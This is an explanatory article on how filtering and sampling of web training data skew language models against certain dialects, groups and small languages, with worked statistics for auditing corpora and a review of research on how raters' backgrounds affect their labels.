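| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The filters meant to remove harmful text took out more mentions of women, and the similarity filters took out more mentions of men. The first result is partly intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. The similarity filters were poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so filtering increased the flagged sentences' share of the data. A developer who wants to remove abuse needs a separate filter for it.

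The main problem with word lists is that they ignore context. In the same study, "married to" was one of the most common phrases matched by a hate-speech list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The comparison includes only flagged sentences, so these percentages don't measure how much ordinary writing about transgender people the list would remove.

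The same researchers asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. It still suggests that a developer should read a few hundred removed texts before trusting a list.

### African American Language

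Many African Americans speak African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar. "He be driving", for instance, means that he drives regularly. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reported in 2021 that the C4 blocklist removed a disproportionate amount of AAL text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured the loss by running a dialect classifier on C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the whole dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, and the documents labelled AAL from 447,032 to 280,604. It therefore kept 92% of all documents but 63% of those labelled AAL, a ratio of 0.68.

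Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and large language models that rate pages directly. They took 235,490 web documents the dialect classifier had labelled AAL with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number it had labelled White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. To compare filters with different scales, they converted each score to the number of standard deviations from that filter's average. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL.

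How many documents a developer would lose depends on the filter's cutoff, not just on average scores. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A lenient cutoff that keeps 90% of the higher-scoring group keeps 86% of the other, a ratio of 0.96. A strict cutoff that keeps 10% of the higher-scoring group keeps only 6.9% of the other, a ratio of 0.69. The same small difference in scores puts the lower-scoring group at a much greater disadvantage when the filter is strict, and the trend has been towards strict filters such as FineWeb-Edu's.

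The dialect classifier's labels are often wrong. Three native speakers of AAL read a sample of the C4 documents it had picked out. They found features of AAL in only 31% of those it had given a probability of AAL between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rappers, which a good filter should remove. If the web documents in the 16-filter test were similar, much of the measured gap may have little to do with how Black Americans write.

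A second experiment used more reliable sources of AAL, including transcripts of recorded conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the conversations higher scores than tweets or hip hop lyrics. But the researchers had no matching conversations in White Mainstream English, so they couldn't use this experiment to test whether the filters treat the two varieties equally. The evidence that filters remove more text *labelled* as AAL is strong, but the evidence about natural AAL is weaker than it appears from the count of 13 out of 16.

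Loosening the filters might not give a model a better picture of African American Language (AAL). Annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAL features in the filtered C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The annotators also rated about a quarter of the AAL texts as reinforcing stereotypes, though they agreed little on which ones. Conversation transcripts would be more useful, but the web has few of them.

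### Matching captions to images

Pictures from the web come with alt text, which is often useless. It may be a file name, or a string of keywords meant to attract search engines. Developers therefore filter image data by how well the caption matches the picture, usually with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with English text. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, **u**, and a caption into another list of the same length, **v**. Its training raises the cosine similarity of true pairs,

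cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**)/(|**u**| |**v**|),

and lowers it for mismatched ones. The filter keeps a pair if its similarity is above a threshold.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, describe how the best-known open datasets used this method. The non-profit LAION started with 50 billion pairs and kept about a tenth of them as LAION-5B, using a similarity threshold of 0.28 for English captions. The makers of DataComp, a research benchmark, collected 12.8 billion pairs, and their standard filter kept the top 30% by similarity. Developers have used such datasets to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

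Hong and colleagues repeated the DataComp filtering step on a sample of 12.8 million pairs to see which passed. In a subset of 100,000, 35.5% of captions were in English before filtering, and 48% of those passed. Since 30% of all pairs passed, the pass rate for other languages must have been about 20%, and English must have risen to roughly 57% of the captions that remained. Among the other languages, rarer ones tended to pass less often. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because filtering shrinks groups that were already small.

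They found a similar pattern for gender, using Amazon's face-recognition software to label the faces. Among 11,000 pictures with a single face, the software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Older women and younger men fared worst. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words.

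The filter did not amplify every imbalance. When the researchers grouped faces by their resemblance to a reference set of photos, the "White" group was by far the largest, yet it passed the filter less often than the "Black" and "Latino" groups. These groupings are a program's guesses, and such programs make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Some websites also have more careful alt text than others, so a low pass rate can reflect poor captions. But the filter's bias toward English clearly comes from the text CLIP was trained on.

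A picture and its caption can match closely and still be unsafe to use. LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse images in it.

### What developers gain from filtering

Developers filter because it improves their models, at least on the tests they use. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scores higher than one trained on unfiltered FineWeb, or on any other open web dataset that the developers tried, especially on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics, ARC has school science questions, and OpenBookQA asks about elementary science facts. On MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model matched the final score of one trained on Matrix, another open dataset, after almost ten times fewer tokens. Training on fewer tokens costs less, which matters a good deal to a university or a start-up. Filtering also keeps millions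 of pages of spam out of the training data, along with pages by some people who never wanted a company to train on them.

All three benchmarks test textbook knowledge, so a filter that selects educational pages suits them well. They don't test whether a model can interpret a message in AAL or identify what a home inspector looks for in a damp basement. Deas and colleagues labelled 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents as AAL, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb. A developer who looked only at MMLU would see an improvement and have no reason to notice the smaller share of AAL.

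DataComp chose its filter partly for accuracy on ImageNet, which has a large share of American photos. A filter could do well on that test because it favours American pictures.

Stricter filtering doesn't always help, even by the usual measures. In a 2021 experiment cited by both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues, Gao found that aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at downstream tasks. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan argue that FineWeb-Edu and similar datasets have become too narrow. Their method combines looser rules, a classifier that scores several aspects of quality separately, and sampling that favors variety. They report an average gain of 1.8% over leading open datasets for a 3-billion-parameter model.

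They changed several steps at once, so the looser rules may not explain the result. It does at least show that a developer can keep more kinds of text without lowering benchmark scores. Li and colleagues exempted only mathematics, science and code from the rules, but a developer could exempt text in a dialect or from a region that the tool must serve. Developers can also choose different reference texts. A classifier for a tenants' advice service could learn from good answers on housing forums instead of Wikipedia.

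### A check that anyone can run

Anyone with access to a filter can test it on two groups of writers. The tester collects texts from both groups that are as alike as possible in topic, length and type, runs the filter with the cutoff the developer will use, and divides one group's pass rate by the other's. If the filter keeps 300 of 1,000 texts from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B, the pass rates are 30% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.67.

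Chance alone can produce a gap in a small sample. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

√((1 − 0.30)/300 + (1 − 0.45)/450) = 0.060,

which gives a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.75. With only 100 texts per group, the interval would run from 0.46 to 0.96, too wide to tell a severe problem from a trivial one.

A filter with this ratio also reduces group A's coverage. If group A wrote 10% of the crawled text and group B the rest, A's share after filtering is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.405), or 6.9%. If A makes up 20% of the target population, its coverage ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.34. Most developers apply several filters in a row, and two independent filters with a ratio of 0.67 each would have a combined ratio of 0.44, so it is worth testing the full sequence as well as each filter.

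The hard part is making sure that the texts really are comparable. Here is how the same 30% and 45% could arise from a filter that treats the two groups identically within each topic:

| Topic | Group A: kept | Group B: kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 150 of 250 (60%) | 375 of 625 (60%) |
| Personal stories | 150 of 750 (20%) | 75 of 375 (20%) |
| All texts | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

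Suppose a filter removes more of group A's writing only because group A writes more personal stories. Matching pages by topic would bring the ratio between the groups to 1, even though group A still loses more of its writing and the model still learns less from it. A developer who saw only the matched ratio could miss this loss, so both ratios are worth reporting. The unmatched ratio, from a random sample of each group's pages, measures the loss, and the matched ratio helps to find the cause. If the cause is topic, the remedy is to change which topics the filter favours. If a gap remains after matching, dialect or style is the more likely cause.

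Differences in length can also skew the comparison, because many filters give longer texts higher scores. In the test of 16 filters, the AAL documents averaged about 510 words or tokens and the others about 785. The source matters too, since comparing one group's tweets with another group's news articles mostly measures the difference between tweets and news.

Wrong group labels can raise or lower the ratio. If half the texts labelled A came from group B's writers, the filter would keep 37.5% of all the texts labelled A and the ratio would rise to 0.83, hiding part of the gap. If that half were lists of search terms instead, the filter would rightly remove nearly all of them and the gap would look larger than it is. Members of the group should read a sample of the texts before anyone runs the filter.

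For the closest match, a developer could ask people who speak both language varieties to write the same text in each, such as a complaint to a landlord, and then compare the filter's scores within each pair. The two texts would have the same topic and nearly the same length. They are more artificial than real web pages, so they complement the unmatched sample but can't replace it.

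## Checking scraped text in small languages

Comparing how often a filter keeps two groups' texts is useful only if the texts are in the language they are labeled as. A small language here is one with little usable text online, however many people speak it, and much of the text scraped for such languages is mislabeled. The Lombard section of a corpus may contain Romansh, raw machine translation or thousands of near-copies of one template, and the published word count includes all of it.

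About 3.5 million people in northern Italy and southern Switzerland speak Lombard. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, measured how much of the Lombard in public corpora is usable. They drew 100 random examples from each corpus, and a native speaker marked each one as correct, correct but short, boilerplate, a wrong translation, the wrong language, or not language at all. Only the first two categories count as usable. Of ten samples of scraped text, six were less than 25% usable and two were exactly 25% usable. The last column here multiplies each corpus's size by its usable share:

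| Scraped corpus | Lombard examples | Usable in the sample | Implied usable examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLLB (pairs with English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 87,000 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 193,000 |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 154,000 |
| WikiMatrix (pairs with English) | 10,435 | 25% | 2,600 |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 340 |

HPLT has nearly five times as many examples as Glot500 but only about a quarter more usable ones. These estimates are rough because each is based on 100 examples. NLLB's 1% also understates how much of its Lombard text is usable on its own, because a good Lombard sentence counts as unusable if the English sentence paired with it is wrong.

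The categories come from *Quality at a Glance* (2022), in which Kreutzer and colleagues checked 205 language corpora from five public datasets in the same way. Most of today's corpora are newer than that audit but have the same faults.

The usable text also leaves out many Lombard speakers. Lombard has no standard spelling, so Signoroni and Rychlý used a classifier to sort the valid examples by spelling system. Western systems dominate in every dataset except CulturaX, which is 98% Eastern, and bots wrote nearly all of that Eastern text. A tool for people in Bergamo, who speak an Eastern variety, would have almost nothing to train on. Many examples were too short or too neutral to classify with confidence, so the exact shares are uncertain.

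### Text in the wrong language

Developers sort a crawl by language with a language identifier, a program that has learned which words and letter sequences are typical of each language. Even a very accurate identifier can put many wrong pages in a small language's section. Suppose a crawl holds 10,000 pages in a small language and 10 million in a related, larger one. The identifier recognises 95% of the small language's pages and mislabels 0.1% of the larger language's pages as the small one. The small language's section then has 9,500 correct pages and 10,000 wrong ones, so more than half of it is in the wrong language.

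Hebrew text is sometimes mislabelled as Yiddish, a Germanic language written in Hebrew letters. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found in *MAMELOSHNLM* that 21.9% of the roughly 144,000 documents in the Yiddish section of mC4, Google's multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, were in Hebrew. In the Lombard sample from HPLT, most of the noise was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Glot500 had Romanian car advertisements.

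The amount of text labelled as each language can suggest errors. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, point out that HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, have much more Bosnian than Serbian and no Montenegrin. Their own crawl has 3.7 billion words of Serbian and 1.0 billion of Bosnian. They suspect that the language identifiers confuse these closely related languages, though they did not check the pages. In their own corpora, they label pages by national web domain where there is one, and use a specialised classifier only for domains such as .com.

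Slovak has about five million speakers and is closely related to Czech, a larger language. FineWeb2 has an extra word-list filter to remove text in related languages, but applies it only where measured contamination exceeds 10%, so Slovak is not filtered this way. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to look for faults in FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents. In each of three runs, the agent could count and search freely but read at most 300 documents. It wrote a rule for each suspected fault to select matching documents, and a native speaker then judged a sample of them without seeing their web addresses.

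One rule flagged 0.12% of the corpus as Czech, and the speaker found 53% of the sampled documents faulty. Another flagged 0.17% as mixing Czech and Slovak, and the speaker found 81% of that sample faulty. These amounts are small compared with the Hebrew in the Yiddish section, as one would expect when the section is large. The study did not measure how much Czech the rules missed.

### Boilerplate and content farms

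Boilerplate is text that a template repeats from page to page, such as menus, cookie notices and automatically written stubs. Software that removes duplicates often misses it because each copy has a different name or number. All 100 of the CulturaX examples were in Lombard, so a language identifier would not have flagged any of them. But 93 were boilerplate, almost all of them stubs about towns and railway stations that bots had written for Wikipedia.

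Content farms are harder to catch, since software can generate different text for every page. The largest fault in the Slovak corpus was a farm of 1,408,437 documents on a free web-hosting service. It made up 5.3% of the documents and, because its pages were long, 12.3% of the words. In one 2023 crawl, it accounted for 38.7% of all Slovak documents. FineWeb2's filters had not removed it. Its average language score was 0.98, three other language identifiers all classified 87% of it as Slovak, and no page resembled enough others to count as a duplicate.

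The native speaker judged 19 of the farm's documents and found 74% faulty, with a 95% interval from 51% to 88%. Faulty pages on these sites therefore probably make up 2.7% to 4.7% of the corpus, a little less than the headline figure.

### Machine translation

The owner of an online shop can use software to publish its pages in a hundred languages at almost no cost. The English pages add very little to the English text already online, but a few thousand such sites can contain more text in a small language than its native speakers have ever posted. A language identifier accepts these pages because they are more or less in the right language.

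Katz and colleagues searched mC4's Yiddish section for pages that had the Yiddish language code in their addresses and seemed to belong to sites automatically translated into many languages. They also ran a second language identifier over the whole section and checked hundreds of domains and a sample of pages by hand. They concluded that at least 29.8% of the documents were machine-translated and that 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. Most of the rest was Hebrew, and the last 6.2% was a mixture of fragments, multilingual pages and small, uncatalogued Yiddish sites, so the true share of native Yiddish could be slightly above 42.2%. The share of machine translation could also be higher, because a translated page with an ordinary address is easy to miss.

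Yiddish has many everyday words that come from Hebrew and Aramaic. Their rate was 10.2% in the native sources but 3.6% in the machine-translated pages. Someone who learned Yiddish from the translated pages would understand much of the language, but their own Yiddish would sound unusually German.

The problem appears to be growing. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues had people inspect the 250 sites that supplied the most text to their western South Slavic corpora, and removed those that consisted mainly of machine translation, generated text or garbled characters. This removed 1% of texts from the 2021–2022 crawl and 15% from the 2024 crawl. They plausibly attribute the rise to the spread of text generators, but did not test this explanation. The earlier inspection covered only Slovenian and Croatian, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same languages.

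It is also easy to suspect machine translation wrongly. The agent in the Slovak study reported a translation farm of about 74,000 documents, but the native speaker found only 1 of 14 faulty, a rate no higher than in a random sample of the corpus. The speaker judged only whether the text was in Slovak and useful, so some of the pages could still be fluent machine translations. Šuppa and colleagues published the rule but marked it as unconfirmed.

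### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia, which developers tend to trust, can be a very unreliable source of text in a small language. On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee, which decides on opening and closing Wikipedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) lists the reasons. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator, an academic expert in the language, had to find and delete. The committee concluded that the edition risked harming the language and moved what remained to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps projects that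 are not ready to be full editions.

Most of the damage came from people who did not speak Greenlandic. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, they had filled much of the edition with machine translations containing grammatical errors and meaningless words.

Greenlandic is one of several among Wikipedia's more than 340 editions that contain a lot of machine translation. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, published the same month, volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated text.

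### From bad pages to bad models

The "doom spiral" in the title of the MIT Technology Review article is a loop in which models learn a language from bad translations and then produce more of them. The first half of the loop is well documented, since people have read the badly translated Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source for a language with few speakers, according to the article, so a developer who scrapes the web will probably collect these pages. How much they damage a model is mostly inferred.

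The best evidence comes from Yiddish. Katz and colleagues took 5,287 sentences written by native Yiddish speakers and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B translate the English versions back into Yiddish. Words from Hebrew and Aramaic made up 6.2% of the content words in the originals but 1.6% in Llama's translations. For example, Llama often replaced the usual words for "family" and "face" with Germanic ones. The machine-translated web pages show the same tendency.

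This fits the idea that Llama's Yiddish comes partly from such pages, but nobody outside Meta can check because the company has not published the training data. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on very little Yiddish of any kind falls back on German, which it handles far better. Telling these explanations apart would require training one model with the translated pages and another without them, which the study did not do.

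In one experiment, Llama was trained further on 915 million words of Yiddish, mostly from scanned books, together with some English. The rate of Hebrew and Aramaic words in its translations rose to 4.7%. More native text therefore helps a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show how much removing bad text would have helped. COMET, a commonly used automatic measure of translation quality, had a correlation of only 0.23 with how well a translation kept these words, so a developer who relied on it could easily overlook their loss.

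### How sampling repeats the faults

If a developer drew training text in proportion to each language's size, a model would hardly ever see the small languages. Many developers therefore raise each size to a power *a* between 0 and 1. If language *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the corpus, its share of the training text becomes

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢᵃ / Σ *p*ⱼᵃ.

For mT5, the model for which it built mC4, Google sampled each language in proportion to its share of the corpus raised to the power 0.3. In a corpus that is 99% one language and 1% another, this gives 0.99^0.3 = 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 = 0.251. Dividing each by their sum, 1.248, gives the large language about 80% of the training data and the small one about 20%. If the training run is as long as the corpus, the model trains on the large language's text 0.8 times on average and the small language's text 20 times.

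| Exponent | Small language's share of training | Passes over its text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

Repeating a small language's text during training also repeats its errors. If the text resembles the Yiddish section of mC4, a model that makes 20 passes over it trains 20 times on every machine-translated shop page and every Hebrew page mislabelled as Yiddish.

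Cleaning the section first can nearly double native text's share of training. Suppose the developer keeps only the 42.2% from known sources and, for simplicity, all documents are equally long. The section shrinks from 1% of the original corpus to 0.42%, but because of the exponent, its share of training falls only from 20% to 16%. All of that 16% is native text, whereas without cleaning, native text would have made up 42.2% of 20%, or 8.5%. The drawback is that each remaining document is now repeated about 39 times in training, and the model learns less with each pass over text repeated that often.

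### Auditing a section by hand

An audit should use the text that will actually go into training, after all filtering. A random sample of 100 documents is enough for a first estimate, and it is almost as informative about a section of two million documents as about one of 20,000. If a share *p* of *n* documents is usable, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the whole section:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

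In HPLT's Lombard data, 12 of 100 examples were usable, so the interval runs from 7% to 20%, or roughly 110,000 to 320,000 usable examples. With 48 usable out of 400, it would run from 9% to 16%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For NLLB's 1 in 100, it gives a lower limit below zero, while Wilson's gives 0.2% to 5.4%.

A fault that affects 1% of documents has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. A fault's share of documents can also differ a lot from its share of words when the affected pages are unusually long, as the Slovak farm's were. A developer who wants to estimate the share of words can draw documents with a probability proportional to their length.

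The readers should be at least two native speakers, from different regions if the language varies as much as Lombard does. The categories from the Lombard audit work well, with one added for apparent machine translation. Readers should also note the dialect when they can tell. The definitions need to be in writing before anyone starts. Kreutzer and colleagues found 12% of WikiMatrix's English–Lombard pairs usable, while Signoroni and Rychlý found 25%. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so the readers probably applied different standards. In the Slovak study, the annotator had already labelled 117 of the 255 documents when the definition of junk changed.

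Readers should first judge the text without seeing its web address, so that a suspicious site name doesn't sway them. They can then check the address, which may reveal that text that reads well is a machine translation.

It also helps to look where faults are likely, such as in the 250 largest sites, as the South Slavic corpora showed, and in documents with low language scores. When Šuppa and colleagues gave the same AI model 300 low-scoring documents to read, without any search tools, it proposed four rules that the native speaker's labels confirmed. That was more than the agent produced in any single run, at less than half the cost. These extra samples help to find faults, but only the random sample can give the usable share, because the others are chosen from places where faults are likely.

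Audits go out of date quickly. When Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues recrawled the same national webs after two to three years, an average of 82% of the texts were new. A developer who adds a new crawl needs to audit a new sample, and should base both the coverage ratio and the sampling exponent on the usable text instead of the labelled total. If the audit leaves only a few thousand good pages, repeating them more often is a poor substitute for new text from speakers.

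## Choosing the people who rate and label

Developers train a model on scraped text and then on human feedback. The people who are easiest to reach for feedback are seldom a fair sample of the people the tool will serve, and web pages that are easy to collect have the same problem.

### Who does the work

Researchers recruit many of their raters on crowd platforms, websites where people sign up to do short tasks for pay. Amazon's Mechanical Turk made the practice popular, and Prolific caters mainly to academic researchers. Large companies also use contractors, many of whom work for outsourcing firms. For specialised subjects, developers hire experts such as doctors or programmers. Users also rate answers by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, or by voting on Arena, a public website that shows two models' answers side by side.

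Prolific's workers are concentrated in a few rich countries. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its active pool at about 102,000 people in the United States, 53,500 in the United Kingdom and 12,800 in Canada. Relative to population, Britons are about two and a half times as common in the pool as Americans. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) reports that, outside the US and the UK, the pool is heavily skewed towards Europe and North America.

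Participants also tend to be young. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. They aimed for a balance of ages, but 44% of the participants were 18 to 30 and only 4% were over 60.

Less is known about contractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a technology workers' union and a non-profit, surveyed 160 data workers in the US. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Three unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones would lower the effective wage to $13.60 an hour. The survey was not a random sample, and a union may hear more from unhappy workers. Still, 87% said they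 regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for, which is bad for both the workers and the data.

Outsiders seldom learn who rated a commercial model's answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe the supply chain behind this work as "highly opaque". Kirk and colleagues list missing information about raters among the common faults of public research datasets. Nobody can calculate a coverage ratio for raters without knowing their countries and ages.

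### What raters find offensive

Some early evidence that raters' beliefs affect their labels came from work on toxicity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American Language (AAL), and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. Participants also answered questions about their identity and beliefs, including a standard measure of racist beliefs.

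People with higher scores for racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so these scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's average ratings (0.51² = 0.26). Conservatives also tended to find the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.37. Race made a smaller difference. Black participants gave an average rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave 3.59. But conservatives and people with high scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate the AAL posts as toxic.

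In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but this time Sap and colleagues report no significant link between those ratings and the raters' race, gender or politics. They also tested Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low. Developers also use detectors of this kind to filter web crawls.

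### Training models on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues measured group differences and then trained models on each group's ratings. They took prompts about gender from existing test sets and generated answers with an open model that lacked safety filtering, so that participants would see plenty of objectionable text. German participants read translations. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness and sensitivity, which produced 27,375 ratings. Each scale had five points, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

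| Raters | Compared with | Significant differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | Women | Toxicity 18% lower, stereotypical bias 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity 27.9% higher, emotional awareness 27% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity 58% higher, emotional awareness 44% higher |
| Ages 51 to 60 | Ages 18 to 30 | Helpfulness 40.6% lower |

These percentages are probably differences in odds, not in average scores, because they come from a regression that models the odds of choosing a higher point on the scale. If half of women call an answer toxic (odds of 1 to 1), odds 18% lower for men would mean that 45% of men call it toxic. Many other comparisons showed no significant gap, including toxicity ratings by politics and by ethnicity.

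In the training experiment, the researchers used direct preference optimization to train seven open models separately on equal numbers of ratings from each of two contrasting groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' outputs. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was about the same. Training on toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, or vice versa.

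The second result may seem odd because conservative and Black raters had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness. A plausible explanation is that a model learns a stricter standard from raters who give fewer high marks. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a judge that favored different answers might have ranked the models differently. The sample was also small for some groups. The 138 Black participants gave a total of 690 ratings on each scale, all for gender-related answers.

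### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to cover more countries and topics. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model, and nearly all then talked with models from a set of 21. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values, and two on something controversial where they lived.

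Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued talking with the highest-rated model. An anonymous code links each rating to the participant's survey answers. The dataset includes census-matched samples from the US and the UK, plus smaller samples from 33 studies of other countries.

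With these links, the researchers could see that raters differ in what they ask as well as in how they judge. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. If a developer lets raters choose their own prompts, the data will therefore reflect their interests as well as their opinions. Raters also disagreed about answers to the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious people asked nearly identical versions of "Does God exist?", and their preferences still differed.

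The values people stated in the survey were only weakly related to how they rated answers in conversation. A developer who asks people only about their principles may therefore learn little about which answers they will like.

Model rankings also changed with the sample. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

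Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from the US sample, took the model those people rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Panels made up only of men tended to give worse results for everybody else. A panel of 100 white people scored slightly higher on the population's average rating than a representative panel did, but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four.

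### How much demographics explain

Researchers disagree about how much a rater's demographics matter, partly because they ask different questions. Some ask whether groups differ on average, and others ask whether knowing a person's group helps predict that person's ratings.

Average ratings differ between demographic groups on some tasks. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They recruited similar numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. A random Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a random white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

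Combinations of traits mattered more than single traits. For each group, Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for all Black raters but about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. The choice of images may exaggerate such differences, because the researchers favoured images that had divided trained safety raters.

General preferences between chatbot answers can also vary by group. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that votes on Arena agree far more within language groups than overall. A model can write better Polish than Korean, so differences between language groups don't necessarily reflect different values.

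Predicting how individuals will rate a text is much harder. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, then added either the rater's age, gender, race and education or an identification number. Demographics improved the predictions a little, but the number improved them far more, because the model could learn each person's rating habits. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics gave practically no benefit. Much of the earlier gain had come from raters with a unique combination of traits, which identified them as the number did.

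Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied four datasets of hateful, toxic and offensive language. In the two they analysed as a whole, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, but traits mattered in combination with each other or with the wording. For example, in one dataset, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. Attitudes, such as how much someone cares about protecting vulnerable people, often predicted ratings better than demographic traits did.

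An earlier analysis of one of these datasets found demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues did not, and they suggest this may be because their statistical model accounts for each rater's general strictness. A model that doesn't can treat 50 labels from one harsh rater as 50 independent pieces of evidence about his age group.

The task also matters when choosing raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that group identity influences labels mainly on socially charged subjects and does not consistently explain ratings of sentiment or of how similar two words are. It also warns against inferring an individual's views from a group average.

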